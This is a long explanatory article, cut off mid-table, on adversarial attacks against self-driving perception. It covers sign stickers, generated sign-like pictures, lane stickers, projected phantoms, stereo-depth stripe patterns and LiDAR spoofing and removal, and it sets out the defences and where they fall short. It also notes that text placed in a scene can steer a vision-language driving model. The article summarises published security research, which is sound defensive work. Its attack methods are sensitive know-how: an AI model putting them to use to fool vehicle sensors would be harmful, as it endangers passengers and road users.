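# Adversarial attacks on self-driving systems and the limits of robustness to known attacks

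## How a self-driving system works and where an attacker can act

A self-driving system is the set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a person. It measures the road many times a second and turns those measurements into driving commands. Neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, handle much of this conversion. Someone who chooses the input carefully can make these networks err on a scene that a human driver would read without trouble. Researchers have studied this weakness since 2013, and they call such manipulation an adversarial attack. On the road, the input might be a sticker on a sign, a projected light, a laser pulse or a printed sentence.

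Driverless cars already carry many paying passengers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had around 4,000 robotaxis in the United States in May 2026 and has logged more than 220 million miles without a human driver, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

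### One scene, stage by stage

A self-driving car might approach a junction with a stop sign while a pedestrian walks towards the crosswalk. In the default version of Autoware, an open-source driving platform, separate programs would handle separate parts of this task, an approach called modular design. Autoware documents its software in detail, while Waymo and Tesla publish only outlines of theirs.

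A self-driving system first collects data from its sensors. Cameras capture images. LiDAR measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses and produces a point cloud, the set of three-dimensional positions where pulses hit something. Radar measures distance and speed, and satellite positioning and motion sensors measure the car's own position and movement. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes using LiDAR for shape, cameras for the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar for speed and for weather that obscures a camera's view. A localisation program then locates the car on a stored map.

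Perception takes in the sensor data, the car's position and the map, and outputs a list of objects. In Autoware's default configuration, a neural network processes the LiDAR points and outputs boxes, each with a position, size, class and confidence score, keeping only the boxes whose score clears a threshold. The pedestrian becomes one of these boxes, but the stop sign doesn't, because the classes in Autoware's *Perception component design*, which range from cars and bicycles to animals and hazards, don't include signs. The car stops because the planning software reads a stop line that whoever prepared the map drew on it by hand. Autoware's *Stop line* gives the steps for drawing one.

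A sticker that makes a camera model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign could seriously affect a car that reads signs, but it has no effect on a car that never looks for them. Waymo also uses detailed maps, but as one input among several, so the onboard computer can still respond to things the map lacks, such as a temporary stop sign.

Sensor fusion combines camera, LiDAR and radar data into one estimate of the surroundings. One method in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* groups neighbouring LiDAR points into clusters and gives each cluster the class of the camera box it falls into. Another feeds images and points into a single network. With the cluster method, a pedestrian's position comes from the LiDAR and the label "pedestrian" comes from the camera, so an attacker who can reach only the camera might change the label without changing the position.

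Tracking matches detections from one moment to the next, gives the pedestrian an identity number and estimates her speed. It publishes a list of tracked objects ten times a second and keeps her on the list when a detector briefly misses her. Prediction uses her track and the map to output her likely paths, each with a probability.

Planning receives those paths, the map, the state of any traffic lights, a chart of blind spots and the car's own motion. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes one module that handles stop lines and another that slows or stops the car when a person approaches a crosswalk. Planning produces a trajectory, which is a series of positions, speeds and accelerations a tenth of a second apart, usually for the next ten seconds. A separate validation step checks the trajectory before it goes to control, which also receives the car's actual motion. In Autoware,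 control outputs target values for steering angle, speed and acceleration, and the vehicle's electronics turn these into pedal and wheel movements.

Each module treats the previous module's output as correct. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026), a survey of attacks on perception, calls this a critical trust assumption because an early error can affect braking. Autoware relies slightly less on this assumption because it also sends unlabelled obstacle points to the planner by a separate path, for emergency stops. The planner may therefore still treat a pedestrian the detector misses as an obstacle.

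### The designs on the road

For more than two decades, most self-driving software was modular. By 2024–2025, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), end-to-end networks had begun to outperform modular systems on driving performance and passenger comfort. An end-to-end network takes in raw sensor data and outputs a trajectory or steering commands, and engineers train it as a whole. Some of these networks keep recognisable stages inside. *AutoDrive-R²* (2025) credits UniAD, a 2023 model, with first joining all the sub-tasks in one cascade. Others are monolithic, and Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* explains that they have no separate part for detecting traffic lights or lanes. Whatever a monolithic network has learned about them exists only as numbers in its internal layers. In the stop-sign example, an engineer would therefore have no box labelled "pedestrian"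 to inspect. The same document warns that, even without an attacker, a network that simply imitates human drivers may copy the ones who ignore stop signs.

A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end design with a language model at its core. It takes camera images and text, such as an instruction to continue straight, and outputs a trajectory, often with written reasoning. Because the model can read, an attacker can also act through words in the scene.

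Waymo's cars use a hybrid design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data, and a vision-language model for scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane itself is clear. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks the result. Waymo considers language models too slow to control a car in real time. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which compete with Waymo, have gone further towards pure end-to-end driving, and quotes a Waymo executive as saying that such systems fall short of his company's safety bar. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* sees less difference between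 the two approaches, because Waymo's language model resembles what Tesla and Wayve say about their own systems.

The companies differ more clearly in their sensors. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and Amazon's driverless unit Zoox add radar and LiDAR (Jacobs, *Tesla's robotaxi vision faces a reality check from Waymo's head start*). An attack on LiDAR would not affect a Tesla, but if an attack on its cameras succeeds, the car has no other kind of sensor that could reveal the error.

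Research on attacks has lagged behind the move to end-to-end driving. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures, excludes end-to-end driving as an "unusual" architecture. Much of the published evidence on sensor attacks therefore concerns modular systems, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to end-to-end systems.

The effect of an attack also depends on whether a person is supervising the car. In driver assistance, Level 2 on the industry's SAE scale of 0 to 5, a person supervises constantly and can brake when the system misreads a sign. At Level 4 the system drives without any human to take over, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it was designed for. End-to-end networks are reaching private cars largely as driver assistance; *The Era of End-to-End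 Autonomy* lists partnerships planned to begin in 2026, such as the one between Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA. Tesla's driverless Cybercab, which opened to the public in Dallas in November 2026 according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*, has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger who sees the stop sign coming cannot brake as a supervising driver could.

### What makes an input adversarial

An adversarial input is designed to make a model err on a scene that a person would still read correctly. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the related term "adversarial example" for a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants.

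Ordinary hacking changes a car's software or breaks into its networks, and NIST leaves it to conventional cybersecurity. An adversarial input enters through the sensors, and the software runs as its makers built it. Engineers will therefore find no intrusion and no single faulty line of code to repair.

Random noise, such as grain in a night image, also alters the input, but nobody designs it to cause an error. Most small changes to an image don't affect a good model's output. An attacker searches for one of the rare changes that cause a harmful error, often using the model's parameters. A system that tolerates heavy random noise can therefore still fail under a much smaller change that an attacker chose.

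An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that is absent from the training data or very rare in it, whether or not anyone intended harm. The burning vehicle is one example, and the flood that washed a Waymo car off a San Antonio road in 2026 might be another. Some attacks are also out of distribution, such as a computed pattern of stickers that makes a sign unlike anything in most training sets. Other attacks, such as false laser echoes that imitate an ordinary car, may closely resemble the training data. A defence that flags unfamiliar inputs could therefore catch the stickers but would probably miss the echoes.

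### The threat model

A claim that a system resists attack means little unless it specifies the attack. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker knows, what they want, and what they can change and by how much.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. NIST goes further and assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data, because the purpose is to test against a worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. A passer-by can hardly do even that with a robotaxi, because it does not accept test images or report its confidence scores. This makes the transfer attack important, because an attacker can compute it on one model and then use it on another that they cannot inspect. It works when the two models make similar mistakes.

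An attacker can alter the digital image, place an object in the scene or send a signal to the sensor. Altering the image after the camera has produced it is easy in a laboratory, but on a real car it would usually also require hacking the car's computers. Objects and signals don't require that access, but they have to work from changing distances and angles as the car moves, whereas a digital change reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it.

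Researchers usually express the limit on changes to a digital image as a number. If x is the original image, y its correct label and f the model, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. For a sticker, the limit might be its area, and for false LiDAR echoes, the number of points the attacker can inject.

As for goals, NIST distinguishes attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. Most attacks on driving aim at integrity: they hide a pedestrian, invent an obstacle or change the class of a sign. An invented obstacle that keeps a fleet at a standstill would come close to an attack on availability. Written out as threat models, two attacks on the same kind of car rest on quite different assumptions:

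| Part of the threat model | Stickers on a stop sign | False LiDAR echoes of a car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Parameters of a similar camera model, for a transfer attack | How the sensor measures distance; perhaps nothing about the model |
| Access | An object in the scene | A signal to the sensor |
| Limit on the change | Part of the sign's surface; people can still read it | The number of false points and the angle they cover |
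| Goal | The car fails to stop | The car brakes for nothing |

### Known, unforeseen and adaptive

An attack is known if the designers of a defence trained or tested against its type, and unforeseen if they did not. A method published ten years ago is therefore still unforeseen to a team that never tried it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

If a company trains its sign reader on images with small pixel changes, a large sticker is an unforeseen attack, even if the person who made it had never heard of the training. If the company then adds a filter that finds stickers and blanks them out, an adaptive attacker would look for a sticker pattern that the filter lets through, even though stickers are now a type of attack the company knows well. Good results against known attacks do not show that the system would withstand either attack. The reason, NIST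 acknowledges, is that the field has adopted many of its defences because they appear to work in practice, without proof that they are secure.

### From altered files to altered signs

The first demonstrations date from 2013. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio and colleagues computed changes to malicious PDF files that let them evade a detector. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice made image classifiers give wrong labels, and that the same altered images often fooled a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy traced the effect to the largely linear behaviour of such networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), showing that many tiny changes add up when they shift the output in the same direction. These attacks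 altered only digital files. For *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. Lu and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) that the changing distance and angle of a moving car would defeat the effect. But in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car, and their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in most of the frames.

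## Attacks on cameras

Most attacks on cameras begin with a calculation of how each pixel affects the model's error. The attacker then changes each pixel in the direction that increases the error. A program used this kind of calculation to place the stickers on the 2018 stop sign, though they looked like graffiti. Some of the newest attacks, such as stripes that make a pair of cameras misjudge distance, hardly need this calculation.

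### Following the gradient

Engineers train a network by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes, and training moves the parameters step by step in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters as they are and computes the gradient for the pixels. With L for the loss and the other symbols as in the threat model above, the attacker looks for the change δ that will

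maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

For a tiny change, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel's change multiplied by that pixel's gradient. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L at x).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method in 2014, along with their linear explanation of adversarial examples. It computes the gradient only once. But the gradient changes as the image changes, so a stronger attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed amount. Madry and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this version, projected gradient descent, a standard test of robustness. An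 attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a speed-limit sign in place of a stop sign, lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

An attacker needs white-box access to compute a gradient directly. Without that access, the attacker can use a transfer attack, or try many patterns and keep the ones that work.

A simple model shows why a chosen change has a much larger effect than noise. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results to get a score, and reports a stop sign whenever the score is above zero. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Each pixel may change by 0.02, which is about five of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

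To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 pixels together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0.

With random noise of the same size, each pixel independently goes up or down by 0.02 with equal probability. Each pixel still shifts the score by 0.0002, but most of these shifts cancel. A sum of n terms of equal size with random signs is typically about √n times as large as one term, so the score shifts by about √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The chosen change therefore shifts the score about 100 times as much as the noise does. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be 1,000 for an image with a million pixels.

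If the untouched stop sign scores 1.0, the attacker needs half the allowance to make the detector miss it. Random noise would have to produce a shift 50 times its typical size, which will practically never happen, however many noisy images the engineers test. In a real network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the small contributions still add up. But the pixels don't all matter equally, which makes the ratio smaller than √n, and the sum is an approximation that holds only close to the original image.

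### Patterns that survive a moving camera

A printed pattern looks larger to the camera as the car approaches, tilts as the car turns and changes colour with the light, so the same spot of ink falls on different pixels from frame to frame. A change computed for one image usually loses its effect as the view changes, which was Lu and colleagues' objection.

Athalye and colleagues had an answer in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which they called expectation over transformation. The attacker optimises the average effect over many possible views:

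maximise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over transformations t drawn from T.

T is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and each t is one draw from it, for instance the sign at fifteen metres, turned by ten degrees, in dull light. At each step, the program draws a batch of these views, computes the gradient for each and uses the average to update the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues used this method to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

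For a sticker, the attacker may change only the pixels inside its outline, and only to colours that a printer can reproduce. Fine detail that the camera can't resolve at thirty metres has no effect at that distance, so the optimisation tends to favour bold shapes. The result also depends on T. If the attacker simulated only daylight, there is no particular reason to expect the sticker to work at night, and a sticker that works well on average can still fail completely at some distance.

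### Stickers and posters

Eykholt and colleagues averaged over views in this way to attack a stop sign. Using only black and white stickers, they made their classifier output a wrong label of their choice in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. The stickers exploit the assumption that the patterns of light and dark that distinguished signs in the training images will still do so on the road. A defence designed for faint changes spread over the whole image would miss the stickers, because they are plainly visible and cover only part of the sign.

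Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the classifier's task was unrealistically easy because it received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car first has to find the sign in the whole scene. Two standard detectors, which find and classify signs, still recognised the altered ones. The objection was fair, but Eykholt and colleagues overcame it in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) by computing new patterns against the YOLO v2 detector. It then missed the stop sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames when the sign carried stickers and in 72.5% when a printed poster covered it.

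A newer attack uses pictures that detectors take for traffic signs but people mostly don't (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). Such a picture could appear on a billboard or the back of a van, so a road authority could inspect and clean every real sign without finding anything wrong.

DiffSign, a method developed by Ma and colleagues, uses a text-to-image model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture matching a written description remains. Older attacks adjusted the pixels of the finished picture. DiffSign follows the gradient back through the steps and mainly adjusts the starting noise, so the result still looks like a picture of something. One part of the loss favors pictures that the detector confidently identifies as the target sign. Another favors pictures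 that match a description that leaves out the sign's own features, such as the word "STOP". When Ma and colleagues switched off the first part, the success rate for stop signs fell to 0.9%, so odd pictures alone rarely fooled the detector.

The researchers printed the pictures and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across all conditions, the detector reported the target sign in 83.3% of frames. The picture meant to be detected as a speed-limit sign worked in at least 96% of frames, whether in sun, under cloud or at night. The one meant to be detected as a stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sun but only 47.8% at night, probably because the camera could not capture it clearly enough.

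Ma and colleagues computed the DiffSign pictures on one detector, YOLO v5, and then tried the stop-sign version on six others. Its average success rate in sunlight ranged from 64% to 100% across the six. On the detector with the lowest average, success fell to 17% beyond 25 metres. In simulation, an older attack that adjusts pixels directly reached 98.6% on the model it was computed on, but no more than about 20% on any of seven others. This difference matters to an attacker who cannot inspect the target car. DiffSign also fooled the sign readers of two production vehicles. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really understands why pictures of this kind transfer so well between models.

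Part of the explanation may be which features detectors learn to rely on. Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to 100 people and to a detector. When the text was missing, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still reported one in 82% of images. When the proper shape was missing, the detector reported one in 62%. People rely heavily on the word, while the detector relies more on shape and colour. DiffSign exploits the tendency to classify something with the right shape and colours as a sign.

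The pictures are imperfectly disguised. In a separate survey of 121 people, 21% took the picture for a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life. Presumably, many drivers would find it strange, but few would brake for it.

Several existing defences look for patches that stand out from their surroundings, so they work poorly against natural-looking pictures. The attack still succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard, which uses a second model to find and remove adversarial patches. NutNet, which looks for regions unlike clean images, cut success to 44%, but the sign reader then detected only 4% of genuine signs. ContraNet, a third kind of defence, checks whether an image's meaning matches its label. It caught pictures without text but missed those with it, even when people could not read the text. Ma and colleagues suggest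 training detectors to rely more on a sign's wording, because an attacker would then have to include the wording and people would recognise the sign.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker on the camera lens, which alters everything in view without anyone touching an object on the road. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to scratches and models how physical imperfections change the image. These attacks exploit the assumption that the lens transmits the scene accurately. Inspecting roads and signs would not reveal them, though checking the camera before each trip might. The attacker needs at least brief access to the car.

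### Road markings

Lane keeping depends on painted lines. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S by Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese group that tests car security. The group could hide a real line, but only with markings so conspicuous that a driver would notice them. Adding a false line was much easier. When the group placed a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, Autopilot treated them as a lane line and steered towards the oncoming lane.

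The difference is probably because real lane lines are often worn or half covered. A lane detector has to accept fragments of paint as a line to work on ordinary roads, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance by adding fragments. Tesla answered that a driver could override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes, which was a reasonable reply for a supervised system but not for a driverless one.

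In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato and colleagues computed a patch of road surface that looks like dirt or an old repair and shifts the lane detected by OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. This was harder than computing an attack on a sign, because the patch makes the car drift, which changes the camera's view of the road. They therefore simulated the car's motion and optimised the patch over the whole sequence of views. Across 80 scenarios taken from real driving recordings, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took less than 0.903 seconds on average, which is less time than a typical driver needs to react.

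Both attacks exploit the assumption that marks on the road surface show where the lane is. A filter that looks for altered signs would not examine the road. Sato and colleagues also tried generic defences such as compressing, blurring or adding noise to the image, and found none that stopped the attack without harming ordinary lane keeping. A detailed map gives a car an independent check on the detected lane, but many driver-assistance systems don't have one.

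Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, argues that these older attacks have limited effect in practice, because a car that misses a covered stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. (The article is mainly about a different weakness, in which a language model follows a printed command.) The argument is stronger for attacks on sign recognition than for attacks on lane keeping. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, cars left their lane and collided even with automatic emergency braking switched on. A car that has drifted sideways may have too little distance left to stop by the time an obstacle is in front of it.

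### Projected and reflected light

An attack that uses light leaves no trace for investigators to find afterwards, unlike one that uses stickers. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for it. When they inserted a road sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, Autopilot stopped the car in the road. Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device, also issued false notifications for signs shown this way.

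Nassi and colleagues did not need gradients to fool the detector. It mistakes a phantom, which is a projected image, for a pedestrian just as it would a photograph of one, because it classifies the pattern in the image regardless of whether a solid object produced it. A person nearby would see at once that the phantom was a projection. The attack also exploits designers' willingness to let a brief detection trigger a response. They have good reason to, since a child who runs out from behind a parked van may also be visible for only a moment.

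A patch detector would probably miss a phantom because there is no strange texture to find. Training on small pixel changes would not obviously help either, because the network correctly recognizes the pictured object and errs only in treating it as physically present. Nassi and colleagues proposed four small networks that check a detected object's light, context, surface and depth. In their tests, the combined system accepted no phantoms at a setting that kept 99.4% of real objects.

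Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so an attacker can use the victim's own headlights to disturb the camera image. The preliminary study *WIP* (2024) put patches of this material on traffic signs, which caused the model to miss the signs at night. The attack depends on darkness, unlike Ma and colleagues' stop-sign pictures, which lost much of their effect after dark. It always succeeded in digital simulation but at most 90% of the time in physical tests, and such drops are common. The attack exploits the assumption that a sign legible under ordinary light will also be legible to the camera under headlights. Daytime inspections and defences tested only on daylight images could easily miss the patches.

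### Stripes and stereo depth

Distance would seem to be a good test for a phantom, because a projected pedestrian lies flat on the road. One way to get distance from cameras alone is stereo vision, in which two cameras side by side photograph the same scene. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one in almost the same position. The difference, measured in pixels, is the disparity d. With f as the cameras' focal length in pixels and B as the distance between them, the depth is

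Z = f × B / d.

If f is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.12 metres, a disparity of 12 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. The geometry is simple, but it is hard to match the images, which means deciding which point in the right image shows the same spot as a given point in the left.

*DoubleStar* (2021) describes how two separate lights can cause a false match in stereo images. Matching algorithms pair regions of similar shape and colour in plausible positions, with little information about what the objects are. When each light produces a bright spot in the images, the algorithm may match the two spots as if they were one object and report a nearby obstacle where there is only air.

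A repeating pattern causes a related mistake on a real surface. On a striped fence, each stripe in the left image resembles several in the right one, and the algorithm may match it to the wrong one. In the example above, a match 4 pixels off would make the fence appear to be at 7.5 metres if the disparity came out as 16 pixels, or at 15 metres if it came out as 8. The error in distance is larger when the fence appears too far away, because depth is inversely proportional to disparity.

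Engineers have long known of this ambiguity, and Intel has a guide to reducing the "repetitive pattern effect" in its RealSense D400 depth cameras. Attackers took longer to exploit it fully. *Stereopagnosia*, by Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, altered the disparity map with imperceptible changes to individual pixels. These changes also worked against networks with other designs, but they existed only in digital images. Later attacks repeated an optimised texture across a patch. According to *DepthVanish* (2025), this worked in digital tests but did poorly once the patch was printed. Leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures, which formed stripes, made the patch much more effective, and it then also fooled a commercial RealSense camera.

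*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searches among types of pattern instead of tuning pixels, and needs no knowledge of the model's parameters. The patterns it finds outperform those made by tuning pixels and transfer better. The successful patterns had repeated blocks and clear texture in common, which is fairly good evidence that the repetition accounts for most of the effect. If so, keeping a model's parameters secret gives little protection, because the attacker doesn't need them.

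In September 2026, researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities reported that an attacker can control the error with simple repeating patterns. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue et al., 2026) traces the weakness to two early steps: how a camera samples a continuous scene as separate pixels, and the calibration that aligns the two images. When several matches are almost equally good, small differences from these steps could plausibly determine which one is selected. Neural networks for stereo depth have a similar weakness. The researchers tested two classical matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras.

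On one of the cameras, the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework, and in simulation the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the driving test, in which the team projected a small checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle and the perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was.

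The attack exploits the assumption that the most similar-looking point in the other image is the same point in the world. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that the leading existing defences did not work against it. A filter that searches for the dense, noisy texture of a computed patch would probably not flag plain stripes, which also appear on fences, shutters and loading bays. Wong and colleagues made stereo networks more robust by training them on the team's own faint pixel changes, but stripes are a different type of change. The checks against phantoms wouldn't obviously help either, because the vehicle behind the pattern is real and only its estimated distance is wrong.

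Other attacks on depth use the shape or appearance of whole objects. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a vehicle with a computed camouflage that blends it into the background and keeps working as the viewpoint changes. In tests of a complete perception system, the camouflage led to both a missed vehicle and a faulty planned path. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes containing flat pictures that look three-dimensional, and found that these misled depth estimates from one camera, two cameras and several views. A pair of cameras should in principle measure the distance to a wall correctly even if a tunnel is painted on it, so the models' failure suggests that they rely partly on how scenes usually look.

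How much this matters for a given car depends on how the car measures distance. Even a car without LiDAR may estimate depth from single images or from its own motion, and the stripes would not have the same effect on those methods.

The Florida team prefers repairing the matching to collecting more examples of bad patterns. For classical algorithms, their change detects repeating patterns and prevents the software from choosing a wrong match. For neural networks, they modified the models. Both methods use similarity scores to find and suppress doubtful depths. The repair has an advantage over a list of forbidden patterns because it should also help with an ordinary striped fence. An adaptive attacker would look for a pattern whose false match scores clearly better than the true one, which a check that relies on close scores might miss.

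## Attacks on LiDAR and on sensor fusion

Stripes that confuse a pair of cameras don't affect LiDAR in the same way, because LiDAR times the echo of its own laser pulse instead of matching two images. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = c × Δt / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and Δt is the delay. If the echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 60 metres and the object is 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

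A basic LiDAR treats any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength as its own echo. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the sensor records a point at 15 metres. If the beam was pointing at empty sky, the false pulse creates a new point. If it was pointing at a pedestrian 30 metres away, the false pulse can override the weaker real echo and move that point 15 metres closer. The attacker can shift a point only along the beam, because the sensor determines the point's direction from where it aimed the beam.

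In LiDAR spoofing, an injection attack arranges false points into the shape of an object that isn't there, while a removal attack displaces an object's real points until the detector no longer recognises it.

### False objects on an early sensor

Most early attacks targeted the VLP-16, a rotating LiDAR from Velodyne that fires in a fixed sequence. In the first demonstration, in 2015, the attacker's device received the LiDAR's pulses and sent them back. Relaying a pulse can only add delay, so the false object always appeared farther away than the device. In later attacks, which became known as synchronised spoofing, attackers used the fixed sequence to predict the next pulse and timed their own in advance, which let them place points closer to the car.

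In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao and colleagues could control about 60 points, whereas a real car close ahead returns about 2,000. Firing false pulses alone did not produce an obstacle, so they used optimisation, as in attacks on cameras, to find arrangements of points that the detector in Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform, would classify as a vehicle. This worked about 75% of the time.

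*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun et al., 2020) describes a more general weakness. Distant or partly hidden cars return few points, so detectors learn to accept sparse patterns as cars, but they don't check whether distance or an obstruction explains the sparseness. Sun and colleagues placed such a pattern directly ahead of the victim's car, with nothing in between to explain the missing points. They fooled the detectors about 80% of the time without using the models' parameters. They also proposed a defence that looks for this inconsistency, for instance by checking whether laser pulses pass through the supposed vehicle. The defence cut the attack's success rate to 5.5%.

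The defence relied on attackers being unable to inject a complete car. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) showed that this no longer held for the VLP-16. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees, including recognisable shapes of a car and a person. An attacker who can do this no longer needs a weakness in the detector, because the false car has as many points as a real one.

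The same study also cast doubt on much of the earlier research. Of the seven sensors in its injection tests, only the VLP-16 allowed an attacker to draw a chosen shape. Even on the closely related VLP-32c, false points appear in pairs at the same distance because the sensor fires two lasers at once. The newer sensors had stronger protection.

### Timing randomisation and pulse fingerprinting

Makers of newer LiDARs added two features to stop neighbouring sensors from interfering with each other. Both also hinder attackers.

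Timing randomisation varies when the LiDAR fires. The attacker can no longer predict the next shot, so each false point lands at a partly random distance. On the Helios sensor, these distances vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, which is equivalent to just 10 nanoseconds but is enough to blur the outline of a car. On the Horizon sensor, the standard deviation is 26 metres.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues simulated the effect of randomisation on five detectors trained on KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings. Without randomisation, the false car fooled the detectors in 80% to 100% of cases. With it, the average fell to between 16% and 34%. But the result depended heavily on the training data. The team also tested a version of one detector trained on another dataset, nuScenes, and it reported the false car every time, however strong the randomisation. This version needed as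 few as 10 points to report a car and was also among the hardest to blind, so a detector that is good at detecting half-hidden cars may be easy to fool with a false one.

Pulse fingerprinting checks whether an echo came from the sensor's own pulse. The Hesai XT32 appears to fire two pulses for each measurement and vary the gap between them, accepting an echo only if it has the same gap. An attacker who doesn't know the gap has to match it by luck, but about 100 false points still got through on the XT32.

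A hundred points matter much more for injection than for removal. In the simulations, fingerprinting at this level reduced the success of injection attacks by only 3% on average, because many detectors classify a hundred points as a car. It reduced the success of removal attacks by 63%, because a car that loses a hundred points usually has enough left to be detected.

A more complex fingerprint would let fewer false points through but would shorten the sensor's range. Eye safety limits the total laser power, so if a sensor uses N pulses per measurement, each can have only 1/N of the power, and the range falls to roughly 1/√N of what a single pulse would reach. Using four pulses would cut the range by about half.

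### Removing objects without synchronisation

Both features rely on the attacker needing to know when or how the LiDAR fires. An attacker needs this knowledge to make a fake car appear, but not to hide a real one, because the false points then don't have to land in particular places.

The high-frequency removal attack, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues introduced, sends pulses at a higher rate than the LiDAR does. Whenever the sensor is waiting for an echo, an attack pulse is likely to arrive first or overpower the real echo. The target object's points scatter to random distances and its shape disappears. Randomising the LiDAR's firing time doesn't help much, because attack pulses arrive continually. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

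The study covered nine LiDARs and gives its main removal results for seven. For four, the team also simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. The last column gives the number of collisions in 10 trials when the attack began 20 metres away.

| LiDAR | Protection | Points removed in the attacked area | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None of the two | 78% | 10 of 10 |
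| VLP-32c | None of the two | 72% | 10 of 10 |
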